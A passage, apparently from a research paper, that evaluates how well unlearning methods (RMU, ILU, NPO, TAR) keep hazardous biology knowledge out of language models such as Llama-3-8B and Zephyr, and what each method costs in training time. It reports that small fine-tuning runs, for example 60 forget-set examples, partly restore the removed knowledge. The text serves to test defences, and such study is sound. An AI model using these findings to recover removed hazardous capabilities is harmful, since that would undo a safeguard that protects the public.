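The protection is weaker in other tests. Mathematics training restored 0.61 of the loss in a published ILU-RMU version of Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues retrained their Zephyr model on 60 examples from the forget set, which raised its biology score from 32% to 46%. RMU combined with sharpness-aware minimization, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights, rose only from 34% to 40%. An assistant that works on security problems may receive training closer to those 60 examples than to school mathematics. Each experiment also involved only one round of fine-tuning,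 while live use could involve hundreds of updates.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO took 15 minutes of training, and adding ILU raised this to 118. TAR gave about the same protection but took 7,442 minutes, or more than five days. The extra time for ILU is small if a developer removes the skills once before release, but it would be hard to sustain for a large model that needed a new removal every few hours.
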